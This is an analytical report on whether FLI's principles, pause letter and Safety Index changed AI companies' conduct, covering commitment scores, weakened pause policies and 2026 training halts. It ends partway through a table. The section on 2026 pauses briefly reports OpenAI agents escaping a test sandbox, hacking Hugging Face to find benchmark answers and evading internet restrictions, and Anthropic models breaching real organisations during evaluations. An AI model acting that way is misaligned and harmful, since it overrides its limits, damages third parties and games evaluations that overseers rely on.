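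The average score was 53.3%, with a standard deviation of 19.5 percentage points. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%, while Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, while the other companies averaged 40.7%. The forum may have helped its members comply, but they are also among the largest developers and have more staff to write safety documents.

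Companies may have kept more than 53% of their promises despite scoring 53%, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. A company could have protected its models well, kept the details secret and scored zero. Security is the clearest case, because publishing the details of a defence can help an attacker.

The security result also needs care because the paper gives two different averages for it. The average score for protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model, is 17% in the abstract but 23% in a table. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which has a zero in one place and full marks in the other. The error hardly affects the main result, since the overall average falls only to 52.7% if Palantir's three security points are wrong.

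Other choices made the scores more generous. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models automatically received full marks. Excluding watermarking, the overall average would be 47%. Every company received a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Meta's partnerships with two child-protection groups earned it the point for protecting children, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

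The wording of the commitments caused much of the difficulty. Companies promised to "protect children" and to empower their trust and safety teams, but the White House text contains no criteria for what would count. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores (almost a quarter). Two people awarding points at random at the same average rate would disagree on about half, so the scorers agreed only moderately, even though the indicators were designed to be easy to decide.

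The scope of the promises was also loose. The promises seven companies signed in July 2023 covered models more powerful than any then released, so each company could argue that a given model wasn't covered. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best.

OpenAI's 83.3% is compatible with its C in the 2026 Index because the two measure different things. Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had published evidence of taking a promised step, while FLI's reviewers ask whether all its steps together are adequate. A company can do well on the first question because its promises were easy to keep. For example, all 16 companies met the indicator for reporting what their models can do, which the researchers point out the market already rewards.

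The researchers recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show they have been met, fit each company's role, and require regular public reports. Anthropic already had a web page that listed its commitments beside the steps it had taken to meet them. The researchers praised the page but noted that it didn't prove the steps were sufficient.

### How companies weakened their pause commitments

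Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, six months after the pause letter. The policy set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards required at each. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, in which the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

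Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February, calling it a "voluntary framework" and promising more transparency and accountability. But the company had withdrawn its promise that it would pause regardless of what its rivals did. The Future of Life Institute describes the replacement as "consideration" of a pause, which depends on competitors. Firstpost reported that Anthropic told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

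Anthropic's reason has some force. If a careful company stops and its rivals continue, the world may face nearly the same danger while the careful company has less influence over what happens. But this was already true in 2023, when several companies were only months behind OpenAI. Anthropic made the promise knowing it had competitors, and the promise was valuable because it applied even when keeping it would mean losing business.

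The new policy also changes how Anthropic may justify a risk. Version 3.2, from April 2026, allows the company to rely partly on a marginal risk analysis, which compares its models and safeguards with those of competitors. Suppose a new model carries a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and rivals' models already carry a combined 10% chance. If the risks are independent, releasing the model raises the total to 11.8%. The company could call an increase of 1.8 percentage points small, although a 2% chance of catastrophe would be alarming if nobody else were building AI. Five companies that each accepted a 2% risk on this reasoning would together create a risk of almost 10%.

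Anthropic did add some checks. If marginal analysis plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the risk report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose directors. About once a year, an outside party will review whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. Outsiders can therefore learn more about how the company makes decisions, but they have less assurance that it would stop.

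Commentators disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it did, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post written by an Anthropic insider in a personal capacity, replies that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions of the policy warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily think Anthropic had bound itself.

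If the warning was as clear as the author claims, "withdrew" is more accurate than "broke". Anthropic would have broken the promise by training past a threshold without the required safeguards while the promise was still in force, and the change of policy alone doesn't show that it did. But this defence also counts against Anthropic, because if the company could always cancel the promise when rivals made it inconvenient, the promise never offered the public much protection.

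The company also revises the policy often. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A critic therefore has to check which version applied on the date of the conduct being judged. Frequent revision can be a sign of learning, but the number of versions doesn't show whether each change was for the better.

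FLI's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had retreated too. They concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and they criticised OpenAI for allowing itself to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The evidence for these three companies is less detailed than for Anthropic, and FLI's summary doesn't give each company's reasons.

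OpenAI's change is narrower than the word "voided" suggests. Its framework, last updated in April 2025, still lists a halt to development among the safeguards for models at its highest danger level. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to the risks from other companies' models only if it publicly acknowledges the adjustment, the overall risk of severe harm doesn't increase, and its safeguards remain more protective than theirs.

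Even so, such a clause makes one company's safety depend on another's. If safeguards were rated from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 9 and its least careful rival at 3, the requirement to stay ahead of that rival would let OpenAI drop to 4. Other companies with the same clause could follow, until they were all just above the least careful developer. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this if applied honestly, but OpenAI's own leaders decide whether the condition is met.

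The reviewers called the general pattern a "moving goalpost" and argued that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The first criticism fairly describes the four companies' policies, since a threshold has little value if a company can change the consequences of reaching it. The second is harder to establish, because OpenAI's current framework is ten months older than Anthropic's version 3.0, so Anthropic's change can't have caused OpenAI's part of the pattern.

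Judging these changes by Principle 5 leads to a more mixed verdict than the reviewers reached. A clause that permits weaker safeguards when rivals have weaker ones is hard to reconcile with cooperating to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards". But the principle doesn't require any company to stop alone. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, agreed to stop together on verifiable terms. That position fits Principle 5 quite well, although it is much weaker than the promise Anthropic withdrew. A critic who wants to hold Anthropic to a unilateral pause would therefore need to rely on its 2023 policy rather than the Asilomar text.

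### From voluntary principles to demands for law

The Future of Life Institute now asks for much more than it did in 2017. Principle 23 allows people to develop superintelligence if it serves widely shared ideals and benefits all humanity. Its newer Superintelligence Statement calls for a ban that would end only with scientific agreement on safety and "strong public buy-in". A company could claim to satisfy Principle 23 by stating good intentions, but it can't meet the newer conditions by itself because they depend on the judgement of scientists and the public.

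The statement has 106,385 signatures, almost 19 times as many as the Asilomar principles, but little support from the companies it would stop. FLI found that the signatories include six current staff members at Anthropic, four at OpenAI and five at Google DeepMind, but none of those companies' leaders.

Tegmark has also demanded that companies' voluntary promises become law. The 2026 Index similarly concluded that the credibility of AI safety can no longer depend on companies governing themselves, and that it requires outside verification and a minimum standard of practice. Its reviewers also wanted companies to honour their original promises to pause, whatever their competitors do. The two demands are compatible. But if competition led companies to abandon their promises once, that supports the demand for outside verification and makes it unlikely that asking them to promise again will be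 enough.

In March 2026 the organisers of the Pro-Human AI Declaration left industry out, whereas FLI gave AI developers a large part in the 2017 Asilomar conference.

Scholars have criticised the Asilomar process for limiting public engagement and strengthening industry's control over how society governs AI. The record supports the first criticism, since only attendees voted on the wording and the public could only add their names afterwards. People who might lose their jobs to AI, or whose data would be used to train it, had no organised part in deciding how the principles should deal with jobs or data.

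The claim about industry control is plausible but harder to prove. The 23 principles include no call for a regulator, a licence or a penalty, which suits companies that would prefer to govern themselves. But the text would probably have been vague even without the companies, because it needed 90% support. Some of the principles are also inconvenient for industry. Under Principle 15, the prosperity created by AI should benefit all of humanity, and under Principle 12, people should control the data they generate.

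Defenders of the process can reply that industry signatures made the principles usable against industry. When a critic quotes Principle 21 to Google DeepMind, the company can't easily dismiss it as the work of outsiders who don't understand AI, because Hassabis endorsed it.

This reply justifies asking companies to sign, but not giving them a large part in the drafting. Parliaments or citizens' assemblies could write a standard and then invite companies to accept it. But companies may refuse a demanding text, as the leading developers have refused the Superintelligence Statement. Only a law can set a demanding standard for companies that would not agree to it.

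## What AI companies did after the pause letter

The pause letter of March 2023 had no legal force, so FLI depended on the companies' willingness to stop. None of the leading developers announced a six-month pause. OpenAI and Anthropic halted or delayed some of their training in 2026, but anyone who credits the letter for this has to separate its influence from other reasons companies slow down, such as a security failure, a government order or an upcoming sale of shares.

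### Five questions about influence

The attribution test consists of five questions about a company's act and the public appeal that came before it:

1. Did the act match what the appeal demanded?
2. Did the company act after the appeal?
3. Did the company give the appeal as its reason?
4. Were other causes at work?
5. Did the change last?

A lab's actions are useful evidence of the letter's influence when they closely match an unusual demand in it. If a lab had stopped training for exactly six months from late March 2023, coincidence would be a poor explanation. A vaguer change, such as taking safety more seriously, is weaker evidence because it would match almost any appeal.

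Timing is mainly useful for ruling out the pause letter as the cause of a company's action, when the company acted before the letter was written. Acting afterward is only weak evidence that the letter had an effect, because everything labs have done since March 2023 came after it.

A company's own explanation is the most direct evidence of why it acted, but companies have an interest in how their motives appear. A company may say it acted on principle when a regulator forced the change, or avoid crediting a campaigner whose next demand it wants to resist. If a company doesn't mention the letter, that is some evidence that the letter didn't influence it, though it may still have done so.

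Other causes often determine whether a company stops training, so a pause may be weak evidence that an open letter swayed its leaders. Suppose that a company with a serious security breach would stop 90% of the time if the letter had not swayed its leaders, and 95% of the time if it had. If someone initially thought the two equally likely, seeing the company stop should raise their estimate of the chance that the letter had swayed its leaders from 50% to only 51%. Without a breach, the company might stop 5% of the time if the letter had not swayed its leaders, and 20% of the time if it had. Seeing it stop would then raise the estimate from 50% to 80%.

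How long a policy change lasts is better evidence of how much an appeal achieved than of whether the appeal caused the change. If a company reverses a policy as soon as attention moves elsewhere, outside pressure probably helped cause the policy but achieved little.

### The six months after the letter

The companies did not pause, as Aguirre later acknowledged, and the clearest evidence comes from Google. At its developer conference on 10 May 2023, seven weeks after the letter, Google said that its next model, Gemini, was still in training. When it presented the finished model in December, it claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks. By its own account, Google spent part of the proposed six-month pause training the kind of system that FLI had asked it not to train.

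OpenAI came closer to doing what the letter asked, at least in its public statements. At an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 2023, Altman said an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. He said the company was not doing so and "won't for some time". In May he told a US Senate committee that OpenAI had no plans to start within the next six months.

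OpenAI was not pausing in response to the letter. Altman made his remark as a factual correction, in the same appearance where he complained that the letter lacked technical nuance. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so it had apparently gone about seven months without starting GPT-5 before FLI published the letter. Such gaps are normal, because a developer needs time to test and sell one model and to gather chips and data for the next.

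Altman's remark also covered only a model called GPT-5, and OpenAI decides which model gets that name. He said OpenAI was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that had safety issues of their own. Outsiders could not check what the company was training, although FLI had asked for a pause that was "public and verifiable". By November 2023, Altman had told the Financial Times that OpenAI was working on GPT-5.

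Musk's conduct is the most awkward case for FLI. He signed the letter and then, as Dawn put it in 2026, joined the AI race by creating xAI. Nevada's records show that he had already incorporated the company on 9 March 2023, 13 days before the date of the letter, and he went ahead with it after signing. Some critics suspected that he wanted his rivals to pause while he caught up. The dates are consistent with that suspicion but don't prove it, since he had warned about AI for years and had helped to pay for the Asilomar conference.

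Musk did not clearly break the terms of the letter either. FLI had asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and xAI ranked its first model, Grok-1, below GPT-4 when it announced the model in November 2023. This threshold constrained only the leading labs, so a newcomer could observe the pause and still use the six months to hire staff, buy chips and train a smaller model.

When the six months were over, Tegmark told the Guardian that company executives had privately wanted to pause but felt trapped in a race to the bottom. He had not expected the letter to stop them, but he counted it as a success because it had made worry about AI socially acceptable, and he pointed to the US Senate's hearings and the British government's plan for a summit. Tegmark had an interest in finding some success, and his standard was more modest than the letter's request that labs stop "immediately".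 It concerned opinion and politics rather than what any lab did.

### The first safety frameworks

The first safety frameworks are the best candidates for a change in AI companies' conduct in 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September, three days before a six-month pause starting on the letter's date would have ended. OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December.

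These policies meet part of the letter's demand for shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. Each company wrote its own protocols, and neither announced a halt in training while it did so. Neither made its plans depend on an outside auditor's approval.

The frameworks also differ from the letter on when to pause. FLI wanted an immediate pause, whatever the labs' tests showed. Under a framework, a company keeps training until a test reveals a dangerous capability for which it lacks safeguards. *Coordinated Pausing*, a GovAI paper on how developers could stop together after such a result, notes that the calls for a moratorium "were not linked to dangerous capabilities evaluations". It also cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

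Work on those tests began before the letter. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4, published eight days earlier, described how the nonprofit Alignment Research Center had tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. The team that ran the tests later became METR, and it published its own explanation of responsible scaling policies a week after Anthropic's policy appeared.

Governments were also pressing the companies. Seven developers had made their White House commitments in July 2023, and the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The government's list of recommended practices included responsible capability scaling. When OpenAI announced its preparedness team on 26 October, it presented the work as part of both its contribution to the summit and its White House commitments.

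The letter could have influenced companies indirectly, by prompting governments to put pressure on them, and Tegmark suggested something similar. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 alarmed politicians as well as the people who wrote the letter, which could explain both the letter and the summit. The fact that the summit came after the letter is therefore weak evidence that the letter led to it. The letter probably added some urgency, but it is hard to find anything in the two frameworks that can't be explained without it.

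The frameworks lasted, but without all of their original promises. Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, 29 months after making it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

The events that led to actual halts began in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked testing environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. They broke into the systems of at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents were seeking the answers to the benchmark OpenAI was testing them on.

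| When the company announced it | Company | What it stopped or delayed | What it gave as the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | The Hugging Face breach |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations, and for several weeks its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Improving alignment and security |
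| Late September | OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Safety and security work, after an agent got round internet restrictions on 20 September |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January | A higher standard of security and alignment, with no incident behind it |

The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and the Press Trust of India reported the 20 September incident. Around the end of July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* had already reported Altman as saying that the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He may have meant the start of the halt that OpenAI described in August or a separate one.

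OpenAI's two pauses are easy to explain without the letter. A company whose agents have attacked other businesses has legal, commercial and technical reasons to stop and find out why. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also links the halt in parts of OpenAI's work to the breach. As in the example with the 90% and 95% chances, an observer can learn almost nothing about the letter from the halt.

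Anthropic's halt in August has a similar explanation. The company had found a fault in an activity and stopped it. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, and the halt included cyber evaluations.

The November delay is the most interesting of the four because Anthropic denied that an incident had caused it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's announcement, in which he wrote that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had, and wanted time to protect the new model's weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Amodei was prepared to postpone the training further if necessary.

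Other causes contributed to the delay. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had given two reasons why the industry must slow down. They were the Hugging Face attack and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, and which he thought had sped up drastically since the summer. He wrote that every leading company should act "as if OAI-HF had happened to them", using his abbreviation for the attack. A breach at OpenAI had therefore helped shape the thinking behind the delay, although no breach at Anthropic triggered it.

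The delay fell well short of the letter's demand. It lasted six weeks and covered one stage of one model's training at one company, while FLI had wanted every lab to stop for six months. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing their most advanced models, saying they meant to moderate the pace of the work, not halt it, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

Amodei argued that a six-week delay is substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved, and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Moving staff from capabilities to safety is a more convincing sign than postponing a release, though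 these numbers also come from the company.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. It also points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The S-1 listed a delay of "more than a month", to guard against theft of the company's model weights, among the risks to investors. Five weeks later, after the shares had begun trading, Amodei presented the delay to the public as responsible conduct.

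The early disclosure helps Anthropic by making it more likely that the company really moved a date, as the newsletter's author accepts, since a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal liability. But it also hurts Anthropic because its account, "more than a month" and protection of the weights, is narrower than Amodei's in November, which added alignment and a higher standard for the next generation of models. Both accounts can be true, but a reader who has seen only the later one would probably think the decision was more about dangerous AI, and less about theft, than the investors were told.

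Government restrictions caused some of the delays in 2026, so a delay is not always evidence of voluntary restraint. Nolan reports that the Trump administration spent two months of that summer restricting advanced systems. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

It is too early to say whether the changes will last. OpenAI said it would resume the work it stopped in September once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and Anthropic's delay is expected to end in January. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. He wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would also bind Anthropic's competitors and be harder to abandon.

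### Whether the companies mentioned the earlier texts

The companies had a good opportunity in July 2026 to mention the 2017 principles or the 2023 letter, if either had guided these decisions. On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The plain-text copy that akrolsmir (2026) made that day lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62.

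The statement mentions neither the Asilomar principles nor the pause letter. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and their endorsements, as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, don't mention either document. Anthropic referred instead to its own research on recursive self-improvement, published the month before.

The statement is also a much weaker demand than FLI's, and does not call for any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signatories and that "they don't want a pause". thezvi considers the use of "pacing" instead of older words such as "pause" and "shutdown" one of the statement's key moves, because it let people sign without agreeing that the time to act had come. An OpenAI employee who signed it called it the first letter of its sort that they found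 "meaningfully reasonable". If the pause letter influenced the drafting, it may have done so partly as an example of what to avoid.

In its endorsement, OpenAI wrote that "at some point in the future" AI progress might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. FLI had answered the same phrase, "at some point", in 2023 with "That point is now." More than three years later, OpenAI still placed the need for restraint at an unspecified future date, in the same month that the Hugging Face breach forced it to stop training.

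In his September essay, Amodei linked to the letter as an early proposal to pause or slow AI, but wrote that the idea "made little sense back then". He thought the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, and compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He argued that researchers could now make good use of the time gained from a pause or slowdown by studying current models.

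His explanation is coherent and weighs heavily against a direct link between the letter and Anthropic's delay. It is also convenient, because Anthropic kept developing new models in 2023, so its chief executive has a reason to believe that a pause would have been pointless that year and sensible only later. The letter's supporters could reply that security, auditing and regulation also take years to build and that researchers could have begun all three with weaker models. Amodei hasn't moved much closer to FLI's vocabulary either. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

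### An experiment on a code of ethics

Nobody can observe how the labs would have behaved in 2023 without the pause letter, but researchers can test how a statement of principles affects individuals by showing it to some people and not to others. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill did this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). The code, from a professional society called the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), sets out how computing professionals should behave.

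The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers and asked them to respond to 11 short scenarios that each posed an ethical problem at work. They told one group to consider the ACM code when deciding and gave a control group no such instruction. They found no effect on the participants' decisions.

The study was too small to rule out a modest effect in any one scenario. If the 168 participants had split evenly, each answer was yes or no, and the code raised the share of ethical answers from 45% to 55%, the difference would reach the usual level of statistical significance only about a quarter of the time. The researchers would have had a better chance of noticing a pattern if the code had improved answers in all 11 scenarios. Some members of the control group may also have already known the code, or shared its values without reading it, which would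 shrink any difference between the groups.

The result applies most directly to an engineer at an AI company who reads the Asilomar principles. The principles are as general as the ACM code, and reading them would probably not change the decisions the engineer makes soon afterward. The result applies much less to a company, whose executives answer to investors and governments and make decisions in groups, over months, with large sums at stake. Executives may also have signed the principles in public, so ignoring them could be embarrassing. The experiment's participants didn't face that risk because their decisions were hypothetical.

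FLI published the letter to put company leaders under pressure from the public, politicians and their own staff. It never relied on principle 20 persuading the leaders who read it. McNamara and colleagues' experiment had no audience, so it couldn't test the effect of such pressure. Their result is a reason to doubt that reading a text changes people's conduct, but it leaves open whether a text can change conduct when others use it to put pressure on someone.

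### Slow changes in what is thinkable

Tegmark claimed, roughly, that the pause letter made later decisions easier even if it changed none in the year it appeared. On this view, it moved the idea of slowing AI from the edge of the debate towards the middle, so that a chief executive could propose it in 2026 without seeming eccentric. Axios describes a similar change, from a campaign led by sceptics and academics to one that companies' co-founders and chief scientists support. TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* reports that in September Altman publicly agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right".

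OpenAI had already allowed for slowing down in a statement in early 2023, before the letter. In this case the campaigners took the idea from the company and added the demand to do it immediately.

Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* also give other reasons for their concern. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace of progress had been a shock even after three years of testing what AI could do. Stephanie Chan, also at Google, described being surprised every few months and noted that prominent AI leaders, including Hassabis, had publicly supported being able to slow down. These comments suggest that the technology and the public statements of industry leaders did more to change minds than an outside campaign. But people don't always know what influenced them, and someone who first encountered the idea in 2023 might later credit the event that made it seem urgent.

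John Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed an open letter partly to help establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that the others know it, and so on. If five labs would each slow down if the others did, but each believes it is the only one willing, all five will keep racing. A joint statement can correct that belief without changing anyone's opinion about slowing down.

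The heads of the leading labs didn't sign the 2023 letter, so it showed each lab that tens of thousands of outsiders wanted a pause, but not that its competitors did. The companies' own staff signed the 2026 statement, including Amodei and chief scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. One estimate quoted by thezvi is that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's relevant staff signed, with greater support among senior people.

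At least one person, the DeepMind researcher and FLI co-founder Victoria Krakovna, signed both documents. A few such people inside the labs could have kept making the earlier argument between 2023 and 2026, although her signatures don't show that she persuaded anyone. Minutes, messages or testimony from inside the companies could show whether the letter came up when their leaders discussed slowing down.

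## What AI companies changed after being graded

The AI Safety Index's influence is easier to look for than the pause letter's, because FLI asks named companies for small, specific things and checks again months later. We can then use the attribution test's five questions to judge how much credit the Index deserves for a change. But FLI grades nearly all the leading developers at once, which leaves almost no ungraded companies for comparison. In 2025 and 2026, new laws and other campaigns also put pressure on the same companies to do some of the same things.

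### Answering the survey

In FLI's announcement of the winter 2025 edition, Cumming wrote that five leading companies had taken part in its survey "for the first time". Taken literally, this is true only of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. xAI and Z.ai had answered since 2024, and *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) shows that OpenAI joined them in summer 2025.

| Edition | Companies that answered | Share |
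|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | xAI, Z.ai | 2 of 6 |
| Summer 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | 3 of 7 |
| Winter 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Z.ai | 5 of 8 |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai | 5 of 9 |

The Index clearly caused this change in one sense, since without it there would have been no survey to answer. The Future of Life Institute also gave companies a reason to reply. In the first edition, it lowered a company's transparency grade by one step if the company didn't engage. A step is worth about 0.3 points in one of six domains, or 0.05 points overall, so the penalty alone was a weak incentive.

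The survey also shrank from 85 questions in 2024 to 34 in winter 2025. This may help explain why OpenAI answered the second edition after declining to support the first. The shorter length can't explain when Anthropic and Google DeepMind responded, because they ignored the shorter survey in summer 2025 and answered the same questions that autumn.

Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that the replies showed companies cared. He has an interest in the Index's success, and Axios quotes no company confirming his account. Replying to the survey is also a small change, because a company can describe its practices to FLI without improving them.

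Most of the companies have kept the change. However, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports that xAI did not answer its survey in 2026, for the first time since the Index began. SpaceX had bought xAI that February, and the new ownership may have affected this more than anything FLI did.

### Publishing whistleblowing policies

A whistleblowing policy sets out how employees can report misconduct and how the company will protect them from retaliation. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta publish their full policies, as OpenAI already had. By June 2026 only Anthropic, of those four, had done so.

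The Index probably did not prompt OpenAI to publish its own policy. The company did so after press reports about agreements that barred departing employees from criticising it. The Information dates that controversy to May 2024, and an early copy of the policy that FLI links to has October 2024 in its file name. The first Index came out in December 2024.

Anthropic's case is stronger. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), the company had no public whistleblowing policy before the winter edition but wrote in its survey response that it planned to share more soon. It then published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which FLI lists as last updated in February 2026. Anthropic did this after FLI had asked for it, but FLI's summary of the survey response gives no reason for the plan.

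On 30 July 2025, 13 days after FLI published its recommendation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit in Berlin, launched "Publish Your Policies", a second campaign asking for the same thing. Its press release listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral as companies that had not published their policies (AI Whistleblower Initiative, 2025). More than 35 signatories joined, including former employees of AI companies, and WIN (2025), a network of whistleblowing organisations, supported the campaign. One company, which The Information doesn't name, answered with a cease-and-desist letter.

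The two efforts overlapped, because the AI Whistleblower Initiative, then called OAISIS, had helped FLI research the quality of companies' policies. An observer therefore can't separate their effects by asking which group a company listened to. Together they plausibly made Anthropic more likely to publish, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI faced the same two campaigns and did not publish.

Legal pressure was growing too. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law, and requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. This gives a company a reason to write a whistleblowing policy, but FLI's summary of the law mentions no duty to publish one. The EU code of practice, which Anthropic signed, comes closer to such a duty by listing publication of the policy on a company's website as an example of a healthy risk culture.

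The law's influence is clearer at Meta, which told FLI in 2026 that it was developing a procedure for employees to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" arising from catastrophic risk. SB 53 contains almost exactly that phrase. Such distinctive shared wording is better evidence of influence than the order of events, and it suggests that Meta was developing the procedure mainly to comply with the law.

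In Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card*, Tegmark cited Google's transparency about its whistleblowing policy as another example of progress. Google described the policy in its survey response, which FLI published, but it still had no public whistleblowing policy by June 2026.

FLI rates the quality of whistleblowing policies on 29 points drawn partly from international standards, with a maximum of 10 for each. Google averaged 5.6 without publishing its policy, about the same as Anthropic (5.7) and OpenAI (5.4), which published theirs. All three scored zero for checking how well their whistleblowing systems work, for example through outside audits or statistics on retaliation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative also wanted to clarify how far Anthropic's policy covers research partners and other workers who aren't employees.

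In 2026 FLI's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud had handled whistleblowers in ways that were inconsistent with their policies.

### Safety frameworks at Meta and xAI

In December 2024, neither Meta nor xAI had published a safety framework. By July 2025, both companies' safety framework grades had risen from F to D+, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was advising xAI to strengthen its draft. In the winter edition, FLI praised both companies for formalising and publishing frameworks, but their grades in that domain stayed at D+.

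The Index doesn't explain the first publication well. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, seven months before FLI graded any company, both companies had promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. FLI's criticism may have added some pressure to keep that promise, but Z.ai received an F for the same failure and still didn't publish a framework.

Later revisions to the companies' frameworks have a legal explanation. FLI's 2026 report observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks "as US/EU compliance deadlines near". California's SB 53 requires large developers to have frameworks, and EU duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Those duties apply to Meta even though it refused to sign the EU code.

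If the Index had shaped the revisions, they should have fixed the specific faults FLI identified. In winter 2025, FLI asked xAI and Meta to settle who makes decisions under their frameworks, and asked xAI to define how it would respond to worrying test results. Seven months later, reviewers found that xAI still had no defined decision-maker and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. Meta's board still had no power over deployment decisions.

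Meta improved the framework in other ways. Reviewers praised its analysis of how harms could happen, and Meta's grade in this domain rose to C-. In the second version, Meta also promises to publish a specification of how its models should behave. But Meta was one of the four companies that weakened their pause commitments, which they probably would not have done if fear of a bad grade strongly influenced them.

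Mistral offers a rough comparison with companies graded earlier, since FLI did not grade it until 2026. It had published neither a safety framework nor a whistleblowing policy, despite its Seoul promise and its base in the EU. This is little evidence that grading matters, because Mistral is only one company and DeepSeek had neither document after three rounds of grading.

### How many recommendations companies followed

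Many of FLI's recommendations, such as Meta "ramping up" its risk assessment, are too vague for anyone to say when a company has met them. The table therefore covers four kinds of yes-or-no request from the two 2025 editions. It counts each request once per company, even if FLI repeated it.

| Request | Companies asked | Done by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
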